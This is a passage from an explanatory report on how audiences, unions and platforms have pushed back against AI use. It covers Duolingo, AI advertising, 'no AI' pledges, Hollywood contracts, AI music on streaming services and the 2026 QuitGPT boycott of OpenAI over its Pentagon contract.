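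Duolingo's forecast gives a rough idea of the damage. Just after the memo, and before most of the outcry, the company forecast that daily users would grow 40–45%. Growth of 45% would have meant 49.4 million daily users, 1.7 million more than it got, and the middle of the range about 0.9 million more. If the forecast was sound, the backlash reduced Duolingo's daily users that quarter by between almost nothing and 3.5%.

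The rest of the slowdown had other causes. Growth had been falling for a year before the memo, as it usually does when a company gets bigger. The first quarter of 2025 was also unusually strong, partly because of a February stunt in which Duolingo pretended its owl had died, so the following quarter would have looked weaker even without a row about AI.

The backlash may also have had a slower, indirect effect. Duolingo's jokes on social media had brought it many new users for free, and von Ahn said the company stopped posting "edgy" material until people felt more positive about it. If the tamer posts attracted fewer people, the backlash also contributed to the later slowdown in this way, though nobody can tell by how much.

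Duolingo's share price is a poor measure of users' anger. It jumped after the August results showed revenue up 41%, then fell by about a quarter in November, when the company said it would put user growth ahead of short-term revenue. Investors also worried that chatbots and translation apps would teach languages well enough to replace Duolingo, a different concern from users' complaint that it relied too much on AI.

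### What people say and what they click

Data on clicks mostly shows that AI-made advertisements don't do badly, even though half of American consumers told the research firm Gartner that they prefer brands that don't use generative AI.

Researchers at Columbia, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the Technical University of Munich studied advertisements placed by Taboola, a company that runs them on news sites. Over about 500 million views, people clicked on AI-made advertisements 0.76% of the time and human-made ones 0.65% of the time. Differences between the advertisers who chose to use AI and those who did not could explain part of this gap. AI-made advertisements that viewers did not take for AI did better than both human-made ones and those that looked AI-generated. A large, clear human face made an advertisement seem less artificial.

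*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, by Hyesoo Lee and colleagues, found that advertisements made entirely by AI got about 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. Telling people that AI was involved made an advertisement roughly a third less effective, enough to cancel the gain.

The survey and the click data can both be accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100,000 people see a human-made advertisement and 650 click on it. An AI-made one is more eye-catching and would get 800 clicks if nobody cared how it was made, but half of the viewers object to AI and never click on an advertisement they know is AI-generated. If only 10% of viewers recognise it as AI-made, it loses 5% of its clicks and still gets 760. If a label tells every viewer, clicks fall to 400, even though viewers' opinions of AI haven't changed.

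This is the problem of credence qualities again, and it helps explain why System1's panel could love a commercial that YouTube's users hated.

Even people who recognise AI may not act on their preference. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, but changing brands means giving up a favourite drink or a 900-day Duolingo streak. Clicks are an imperfect measure of sales, because people may click out of curiosity and buy nothing. An advertisement can also attract clicks at first while gradually making a brand look low-quality, which neither study was designed to detect.

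### Brands that promise no AI

Some companies now appeal to the preference in Gartner's survey in their marketing. In October 2025 Aerie, an underwear and clothing brand owned by American Eagle, promised on Instagram not to use AI-generated bodies or people. This extended its 2014 promise not to retouch its models. The next month iHeartMedia, the largest radio company in the United States, adopted the slogan "Guaranteed Human" and promised not to use AI-generated presenters or play AI music with synthetic singers posing as humans. It cited its own research, in which about 90% of listeners wanted their media to come from real people.

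Both companies have more to gain from such a promise than Coca-Cola. Aerie's customers want to see how clothes look on a real body, and they are mainly young women, the kind of viewers who gave Coca-Cola's commercial 2.5 stars. Radio stations compete with streaming services that can play any song, and a familiar presenter is one of the few things stations can offer that those services can't easily copy.

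Promising not to use AI costs a company almost nothing up front, but it gives up the savings AI would have brought. If Aerie spent $1 million a year on photography and AI could cut that by 65%, the promise would cost it $650,000 a year. At a profit of 10 cents per dollar of sales, it would need $6.5 million in extra sales a year to make up for that. The promise costs much less for a company that had no plans to replace its models or presenters. Companies that announce it early get the most attention.

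The wording of these promises also limits how much the companies have to give up. Aerie's promise covers people, so the company could still place them in front of an AI-generated beach. iHeartMedia still uses AI for tasks such as planning schedules and studying its audience, and its "Guaranteed Human" promise does not protect jobs. In 2020, the company laid off hundreds of staff, including many presenters, as it centralised its stations and invested in technology that included AI.

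No outside body certifies either claim. Regulators can punish deceptive advertising, but they would need evidence, most likely from a photographer, a presenter or a former employee. Unlike an author who uses the Authors Guild's mark, neither brand has signed a licence that lets a third party take the label away.

A public promise makes it harder for a company to return quietly to using AI. If Aerie used an AI-generated model next year, its critics could quote its Instagram post. Coca-Cola has made no such promise, so it could bring back its AI-generated lorries next Christmas without breaking its word.

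## Film and music, where audiences act beside unions and streaming services

Film-makers have begun to promise in their credits that humans made the work, much as iHeartMedia promised human presenters. *Heretic*, a horror film that A24 released in November 2024, ends with the line "No Generative AI was used in the making of this film." A year later, the Apple TV series *Pluribus* included the line "This show was made by humans." But audiences are only one of the groups trying to limit AI in film and music, which makes it harder to tell what they have achieved. Writers and actors can strike, record companies can sue, and streaming services have their own reasons to want less AI music.

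### What a "no AI" credit leaves out

*Heretic* carried a message in its closing credits that no generative AI was used, though nobody had accused the film of using it. Its directors, Scott Beck and Bryan Woods, didn't expect viewers to wonder about it but wanted people to start talking about the technology, Fox News reported. A24 backed them, according to The A.V. Club's *Heretic directors say A24 supported their anti-generative AI position*, and film fans praised the message, according to PetaPixel's *Horror Film ‘Heretic’ Praised for ‘No Generative AI’ Message on Closing Credits* (2024). Because viewers see a closing credit only after they have paid and watched the film, it can attract customers only if they hear about it elsewhere first.

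Vince Gilligan, who created *Pluribus*, has called AI "the world's most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine", as The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* noted. The Daily Star's *Breaking Bad creator’s new show was 'made by humans'* (2025) took the show's disclaimer as an apparent attempt to reassure viewers that it was made entirely without AI tools. The disclaimer doesn't claim that much, because a show is still made by humans if they use AI to tidy up a shot.

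The *Heretic* credit is more precise, but it covers only generative AI. Visual effects artists also use other kinds, for example to cut an actor out of a background. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) describes such tools as normal in the industry. Film-makers could also disagree about what counts as generative, since software that removes a cable from a shot has to invent the patch of sky behind it. "The making of this film" may also exclude work done after the film is finished, such as posters, subtitles and dubbing, so the credit could still be true of a film dubbed abroad with a synthetic voice.

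Neither credit names anyone who checked it. "No animals were harmed" is a trademark of American Humane, a charity that sends monitors to film sets, but AI credits have no equivalent system. An author who misuses the Authors Guild's mark for human-written books can lose the licence to use it. A director may not know that a credit about AI is false, because effects and editing often pass through several outside companies. As with Aerie's promise, the person most likely to expose a false credit is someone who worked on the film.

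### What the writers won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, was about to negotiate a new contract when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Its magazine, Written By, recalled that members watched with "grim anticipation". The writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days, and AI was a crucial bargaining point, VICE reported. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the resulting contract has these main AI terms:

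- AI is not a writer, and text it generates does not count as "literary material", the writing for which the contract sets pay and credit.
- A company cannot make a writer use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the company agrees.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over contains AI-generated text.
- The Guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

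The first term works mainly by removing a financial incentive to start from a chatbot's draft. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the term, it could generate a draft with a chatbot and hire a writer to fix it for $40,000. Under the contract, the writer who gets that draft counts as the first writer and receives the full $100,000 and the credit. The studio can still generate the draft, but it saves nothing on the writer's fee.

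The contract ran until May 2026. Its successor keeps all these terms and also requires companies to notify the Guild in writing if they license scripts, or the films and shows based on them, to train a commercial AI system, and to report any payment to writers. The Guild describes this as a right to information, and it does not let writers refuse the licensing.

### Actors who don't exist

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023, and its members ratified a contract that December by 78% to 22% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The contract's AI terms centred on consent and payment, which suit digital replicas, or computer-made copies of real performers. They are less useful against synthetic performers, AI-generated characters not copied from anyone, because there is nobody to ask or pay. In 2025 a synthetic "actress" named Tilly Norwood made this gap a major issue in Hollywood.

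Under the 2026 contract, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must show that it brings "significant additional value" to the production, and the union can negotiate over the plan. The studios also agreed to "overwhelmingly" use union actors. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that the two sides did not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means under the deal's arbitration clause. RedShark News reported that SAG-AFTRA's leaders expect the terms to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases.

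According to Particle News, the union can seek damages greater than the pay a live actor would have received. Suppose an actor costs $50,000 and a synthetic performer costs $5,000. If damages were capped at the actor's pay and the union won half its cases, breaking the rule would cost the studio at most $30,000 on average, which is less than hiring the actor. Larger damages can remove that advantage.

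### How much audiences helped

Audiences probably added little to the writers' bargaining power in the 2023 strike. A strike stops production whether or not viewers support it, and the terms that ended this one included nothing for viewers. Companies have to disclose AI text to the writer, for example, but not to the audience. If studios had feared a revolt by viewers, they would probably have promised them something.

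Audiences may still have made it easier for studios to give in, because a studio that thinks viewers will dislike AI-written scripts gives up less by agreeing to limit them. Viewers' opinions could also matter more under the actors' contract. If audiences clearly don't want to watch a synthetic performer, the producer will find it harder to argue that the performer adds value.

The contracts are much stronger than the promises companies have made under criticism. Panache promised that *1666: Amsterdam* would contain no AI-generated assets, but if it breaks that promise, players can only complain again or refuse to buy the game, whereas SAG-AFTRA can take a studio that breaks its contract to arbitration. A union contract also binds many studios at once, so a studio that complies doesn't have to worry that its main rivals are saving money by using synthetic actors. Customers acting alone have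 no good answer to the problem Hirschman saw with exit, which is that leaving a company achieves little when every other company has the same fault.

But a union contract protects the union's members. A viewer who hates an AI-generated crowd scene can't enforce the contract, and the union may trade a limit on AI for something its members want more. The contract expires in June 2030, and SAG-AFTRA will then have to bargain again, probably against studios with much better synthetic performers.

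### The Academy's rules

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has tightened its rules on AI within a year. Its rules for the previous awards, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, stated that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work.

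For films released in 2026, an acting role is eligible for an Oscar only if it was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a screenplay must be human-authored, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). The Academy can also ask film-makers for more information about their use of AI. The announcement does not specify what evidence would be enough.

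The announced rule excludes AI-generated actors from the acting awards, which is narrower than Binns and Thomas's claim that films with such actors are now ineligible. Such a film could apparently still compete for its visual effects or even for Best Picture. The Indie Game Awards, by contrast, disqualified all of *Clair Obscur* over a few textures.

The Academy told NPR that it changed its rules in response to the global filmmaking community, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). Audiences do not seem to have caused the change. Academy members work in film, and many share the unions' interest in human acting and writing.

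### Half of the uploads and few of the plays

Anyone with a music generator such as Suno can make a song in minutes and send it to a streaming service, whereas a film needs a studio or at least a crew. Deezer, a French streaming service, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025. By April 2026 it received 75,000 a day, or 44% of all uploads, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). The share passed half for the first time that July, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026). In October Deezer received nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

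Tidal, a rival service, has found much the same. Houghton (2026) reports in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* that 43% of the tracks Tidal received over 90 days in late 2026 were wholly AI-generated, and that the share was above 60% on 6 November.

Hardly anyone listens to AI-generated tracks. On Deezer, they get between 1% and 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. At a 2% share and an 85% fraud rate, genuine streams of AI music would make up only 0.3% of all streams. On Tidal, 96% of the 27 million tracks tagged as AI-generated had no plays in three months.

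These figures don't prove that listeners reject AI music. Deezer keeps it out of recommendations, which reduces how often people hear it. Many songs by unknown human musicians also go unheard, so a fair test would compare AI tracks with other new uploads. Some AI music has been popular. The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, got millions of Spotify streams within weeks in the summer of 2025, partly through Spotify's playlist recommendations, according to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

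Fraud explains why people upload so much music that nobody wants. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so a fraudster can upload tracks, have programs play them, and collect royalties. If a stream pays $0.004, a million fake plays a day would earn $4,000. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 1,000 plays each of 1,000 songs would be harder to spot, and making that many songs was slow and expensive before AI. Each undetected fake play also leaves a little less in the pool for real musicians.

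### Whether listeners can tell

Deezer often cites a blind test from November 2025 in which 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. The research firm Ipsos played two AI songs and one real one to 9,000 people in eight countries. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, someone who tossed a coin for each would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of people passed, perhaps because the AI songs were especially convincing or the real one sounded artificial. A test with three songs can't show how often AI music fools people in general.

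In the second survey, in November 2026, 80% of people wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among streaming users, 41% wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. But 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has an interest in these answers because it licenses its detection tool to other companies.

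The same survey found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with its own data on more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026. Nearly 57% of them already had at least one such track in their library. The two groups are different, and a library of thousands of songs counts even if it has only one forgotten AI track. Still, many listeners who believe they avoid AI music are probably wrong, a common problem with credence goods.

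The entertainment data company Luminate independently found that listeners' interest in AI music fell between May and November, mostly because people who had been positive about it turned negative. About a third of listeners were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

### What the services decided

Four services have chosen quite different rules:

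| Service | What the rule covers | What happens | Who decides what is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | Label, no recommendations, optional filter by the end of 2026 | Deezer's own detector |
| Bandcamp | Music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI | Ban | Listeners report it and staff review it |
| Spotify | Artists whose public identity appears AI-generated | Badge, no recommendations by default | Artists declare it or staff decide |
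| Tidal | Wholly AI-generated recordings | Deletion from 9 December 2026 | Outside detector and information from distributors |

Deezer's rule seems to have started mostly as a response to fraud. The company says people upload fully AI-generated tracks mainly to commit fraud, and that keeping these tracks out of recommendations stops them from diluting royalties. Listener demand better explains the new filter, which will remove AI tracks from search results. Deezer cited "clear user demand" and its survey when it announced the filter, which adds little against fraud because a fraudster's programs won't switch it on. Steam's players have asked Valve for a similar filter without success.

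Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, banned AI music in January 2026. It wants fans to "have confidence that the music they find on Bandcamp was created by humans" (Richards, *Bandcamp bans all music made with AI from platform*). Audience preference is a more convincing explanation here than at Deezer. Many fans use Bandcamp to support a particular person, which they can't do by buying a song with no musician behind it. Fraud is also a smaller problem, since a fraudster would have to pay for each fake purchase and would lose Bandcamp's share of the price.

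Bandcamp enforces its strict ban partly by asking listeners to report music that seems to rely heavily on AI, and it reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated", according to Blunt Magazine. A musician whose style happens to sound synthetic could be wrongly suspected, like an author whose prose resembles a chatbot's.

Spotify cites listeners' complaints as its reason more directly than the others do. In its August 2026 announcement, it said listeners "don't like seeing an artist profile that seems human" and then learning that the persona is AI-generated. The Velvet Sundown had prompted the same complaint a year earlier. Transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act began to apply nine days before the announcement (PPC Land, 2026), so the law may have influenced the timing, but Spotify had been tightening its rules on AI since September 2025.

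The "AI Persona" badge is a narrow concession. It applies to photorealistic invented artists with a large enough audience, and it doesn't cover how the music was made, so a real singer could release an album made entirely with Suno and not get the badge. To find out whether a real artist used AI, listeners depend on AI Credits, which artists fill in voluntarily. Spotify has a reason not to go further, since it has made deals that will let subscribers create AI remixes of songs.

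Before banning AI tracks, Tidal labelled them and refused to pay royalties on them, but the uploads kept coming. Its head, Robert Andersen, promised musicians that under the ban their work "won't be buried under tracks no one asked for". Musicians' interests and the cost of handling so many files probably explain the ban better than complaints from listeners, most of whom never played the tracks. Because the tracks were so rarely played, Tidal will lose almost no listening by deleting them. It plans to remove about 29 million by early 2027.

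Musicians whose tracks are flagged by mistake could lose much more. Ircam Amplify, which supplies the detector, claims that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human-made tracks. If 27 million tracks make up 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, the other tracks number about 400 million, and an error rate of 0.02% would put up to 80,000 human-made tracks on the list for deletion. That is only about 0.3% of all deletions, so the detector would be very accurate compared with the tools that publishers use, but its mistakes could still affect thousands of musicians.

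Record companies can force changes without help from listeners. In October 2026, while a copyright lawsuit from Universal Music Group was pending, the distributor DistroKid began removing large numbers of tracks. Houghton (2026) reported in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* that the removals also hit musicians who say they did nothing wrong. A distributor sends music to many services at once, so losing its support can be worse for a musician than a ban at Tidal or Bandcamp.

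Unions account for most of the limits in film but none of these rules. A studio needs writers and actors to finish a film, but most musicians on streaming services have no employer to strike against. If 10,000 of them withdrew a hundred songs each, Tidal would still have more than 99% of its catalogue.

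## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

The game studios and advertisers that customers attacked were mostly using AI that another company had trained, but in late February 2026 the target was OpenAI, a frontier developer. It had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks a few hours after its rival Anthropic lost a military contract for insisting on limits. Many people deleted ChatGPT, and some switched to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. OpenAI revised the contract within three days. It is less clear how much the departing users influenced the revision, or whether the new wording prevents what they objected to.

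### A boycott that began over a donation

The QuitGPT campaign started in early February, before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. On its website, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and a technology-industry fund. The campaign claimed 700,000 participants that month, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, though TechRadar reported only 17,000 signed pledges.

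The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave the campaign a much bigger issue. Anthropic accepted military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for tasks such as intelligence analysis. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) But Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can decide to strike without direct human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

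On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the Pentagon's latest wording, which the company said made "virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk". The government had never applied that label to an American company, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

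Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting terms that allowed "killer robots and mass surveillance". QuitGPT kept its demand about donations and added a demand that OpenAI refuse to allow either use. On 3 March, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

### What the new terms added

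OpenAI first published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, with extracts from the contract. It listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract was looser, letting the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and ruling out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this wording did not cover the location records, browsing histories and financial details that data brokers sell.

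On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon understood the ban to cover deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither side had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

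Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance, but said it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Other critics thought the surveillance terms were still weak. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because the government has long described its collection of Americans' data as incidental to targeting foreigners.

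Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites the military's Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them.

Laperruque also asked what "surveillance" covers. The government has long argued that the word refers to collecting data, not to searching data it already holds. On that reading, officials could ask an OpenAI model to pick out everyone in a purchased data set who visited a certain website. The word "use" in the new sentence seems to forbid this, but the contract doesn't appear to define the terms that would settle the question. It was also unclear what would stop the NSA from asking another part of the department to run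 a task on its behalf.

OpenAI responded that it didn't rely on the contract alone. It said it would run the models on its own cloud servers, use software to check for forbidden uses, and keep staff with security clearances involved. These measures may matter more than the contract's wording, but the public can't inspect a classified system, so users who care about the limits have to trust OpenAI.

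### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The most widely repeated number came from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. The daily change had averaged 9% over the previous month.

Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of deletions behind the 295% rise, so it's unclear how many users ChatGPT lost. If 10,000 Americans delete the app on a normal day, a 295% rise means 29,500 extra deletions. If 100,000 do, it means 295,000. With 50 million American users, the loss would be about 0.06% in the first case and 0.6% in the second.

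An uninstall is also an uncertain sign that someone quit ChatGPT, since a person can delete the app and keep using the website or paying for a subscription. Many casual users would have stopped using it even without a boycott. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that about half of the people who seldom use AI apps stop in any given month, and that about a quarter of those who have stopped come back the next month.

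The other figures from that weekend show a noticeable but much smaller effect:

- **Downloads.** ChatGPT's American downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so Saturday's total was only about 1% below Thursday's. They fell another 5% on Sunday.
- **Daily users.** The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. Compared with the previous week it was down only 2%, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.
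- **Reviews.** One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday. By Monday the app was getting more than 5,000 a day.

Claude rose from 124th in Apple's American App Store on 28 January to first on 28 February. By the following Monday it was the most downloaded app in America across all phone systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its downloads had grown 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. The growth started with the news of Anthropic's refusal, so at least some of it came from either a buycott or the effect of publicity on a little-known app. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

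### Counting the participants

In the first days of March, QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants, and soon afterwards 2.5 million. Farrant reported that the 1.5 million included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on the campaign's website. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that the 2.5 million covered people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared the news. Neither figure shows how many people left ChatGPT, because both would include anyone who shared a post but kept using the app, and might count people twice if they did two of these things.

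Some press coverage blurred this distinction. The Business Standard's headline is *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, although the article explains that the number is based on pledges, social media shares and app data. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* cites the campaign's website for 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions. The organisers later gave a much lower number in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the non-profit Psst.org, where they estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org had not verified this estimate.

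At the lower estimate of 200,000 lost subscribers, OpenAI would lose $4 million a month if each had paid $20 for the standard plan, or $48 million a year if none of them returned. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which is $7,500 for each lost subscriber, or more than 31 years of payments. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could check the claim against a share price.

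By June the campaign's counter had reached four million. The count was based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, so 2.5 million is about 0.3% of that number and four million is less than half a percent.

### The months after March

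The reaction outlasted the first weekend. *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower report, published in June (Huang, 2026), put the peak in the week of 9–15 March, when American uninstalls of ChatGPT were about 200% above average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but the gap stayed much narrower afterwards than it had been before.

ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April, according to Futurism. Part of the increase came from growth in the number of ChatGPT users. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reported that monthly users had grown 78% by April. If that is also a comparison with the year before, the average user was only about 30% more likely to delete the app in April than a year earlier (2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.30). The same calculation for March suggests that the uninstall rate per user at least roughly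 doubled.

Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily chatbot users in the United States show a clear change:

| App | January 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Google Gemini | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |

ChatGPT's share was already falling. March was the fourth monthly decline in a row, and six months earlier the share had been almost 52%, as Apptopia noted. If it had kept falling at its autumn pace, it would have reached about 42% by March, so the extra loss was about three points. QuitGPT may account for some of that loss, but so may better rival products and advertising.

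ChatGPT seems to have lost some daily users in the United States, though a falling share alone could mean only that rivals were attracting new people. The market was 3.8% larger in April than in February. ChatGPT's February share must have been between 40% and 45.3%, since it had been falling every month and first dropped below 40% in March. If Apptopia measured the market the same way throughout, these figures imply that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by between 1% and 13% in two months.

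ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. Its share of the global market fell to 46.4% in May, against 27.7% for Gemini, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, but it passed one billion monthly users that month. In September OpenAI announced a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That total may include users of its other products, so it isn't strictly comparable with February's 900 million. Still, an increase of around 300 million makes it unlikely that the boycott stopped ChatGPT's growth.

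Anthropic's gain lasted at least into the spring. Huang reported that Claude had nearly 14% of the American market in May, up from 4.4% a year earlier, and The American Bazaar put Claude's monthly users at 245 million worldwide. Goya, by contrast, had lost its extra customers within three weeks. One difference is that someone who likes a new chatbot has a reason to use it again the next day, while a shopper who bought beans to make a point may not need more.

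The Pentagon dispute can't explain all of Claude's growth. Its share rose again in April, after most of the news coverage, and Huang links its success to professional users. Anthropic also spent about 13 times as much on advertising in early 2026 as it had a year earlier. The dispute probably introduced many people to Claude at once, and many of them liked it enough to keep using it.

### Why OpenAI revised the contract

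OpenAI announced the deal on Friday, defended it on Saturday as safer than any earlier agreement of its kind, and published stronger terms on Monday. The speed of the reversal suggests that the outcry caused it, as do comments by the chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote to employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also said OpenAI wanted to make the clause about purchased data especially clear because there was "so much focus on this".

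OpenAI's official account is slightly different, saying that the Pentagon had always shared its commitment on surveillance and that the two sides added language to make existing principles "as clear as possible". The revision did change what the contract says, since the first version covered only private information and the second names commercially acquired data. But if OpenAI's account is right, the new wording clarified what it had always meant, and critics won no new commitment.

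It is harder to tell whose criticism influenced the revision. The uninstalls began on Saturday, and OpenAI could presumably see them immediately. But they peaked a week after the revision, so most of the people who left did so too late to have caused it. OpenAI also couldn't tell from an uninstall which clause to rewrite. QuitGPT's original complaint was about political donations, and OpenAI made no promise about those.

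Employees made more specific demands and had more leverage per person. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. One research scientist, Aidan McLaughlin, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and the post drew nearly 500,000 views, Nolan reported. Staff also joined outside analysts in asking for independent lawyers to read the whole contract. A company can replace lost subscription revenue with advertising, but few people can train frontier models, and Anthropic would be glad to hire them.

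Lawyers and journalists supplied the content of the revision. The new terms dealt with purchased data, an issue critics had singled out. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees on it. Thousands of people posted questions on X, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions there. He also told staff to expect "very negative PR for us in the short term", according to TBPN Digest (2026). In Hirschman's terms, most of the useful information came through voice, while exit made the complaints more urgent. OpenAI had also given way quickly in 2025, when it brought back GPT-4o after users protested.

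The Pentagon had reasons to agree to the added language. It had just cut off one supplier, and Axios reported that the deal with OpenAI appeared to be in danger if nobody addressed the surveillance concerns. Officials may also have believed that the new sentences ruled out nothing they planned to do, which would have given them no reason to resist. A Pentagon official told Axios that the additions showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The possibility that the sentences ruled out nothing the Pentagon planned to do is also why critics doubted they would achieve much.

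Critics won a partial concession, with OpenAI moving towards their position on surveillance but leaving the weapons terms unchanged. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

### Are limits on military use a matter of safety?

A demand that a company refuse some kinds of military work looks like pressure on how AI is used, and the surveillance clause fits that description well. A model that sorts through Americans' location records does harm by working properly, and better testing would only make it more effective. The objection is to the task, as when players object to generated portraits, though the stakes are far higher.

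The objection to autonomous weapons, by contrast, is about how the technology fails. DW (2026) reported that Amodei argued AI systems are not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a human in charge. A safety engineer would also keep a model out of a weapon until it was reliable, so a boycott in support of that limit is pressure for safety in the full sense.

But the backlash did not change the contract's terms on weapons. The published terms bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only arrangement doesn't allow. That restriction and OpenAI's refusal to supply models without safety training may be real barriers, but both were in the first announcement, so neither resulted from the boycott.

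The revision also restricted only what one customer may do with OpenAI's models, and did not change how OpenAI trains or tests them. Such restrictions count as safety under a broad definition, and this one could prevent serious harm if the Pentagon follows it. But the revision is weak evidence that users could make a developer delay a release or pay for more testing, because those changes would affect every customer and probably cost much more than adding two sentences to a contract.

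### Easy to leave, but for whom?

QuitGPT's organisers took their theory of why the boycott would work partly from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who says that the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* applies this idea to ChatGPT, which it says people can leave in ten seconds for alternatives that are as good or better, and compares the campaign with the Bud Light boycott. The campaign deliberately targeted one company. It did not oppose AI and, unlike the AI critic Gary Marcus, did not ask people to give up chatbots altogether.

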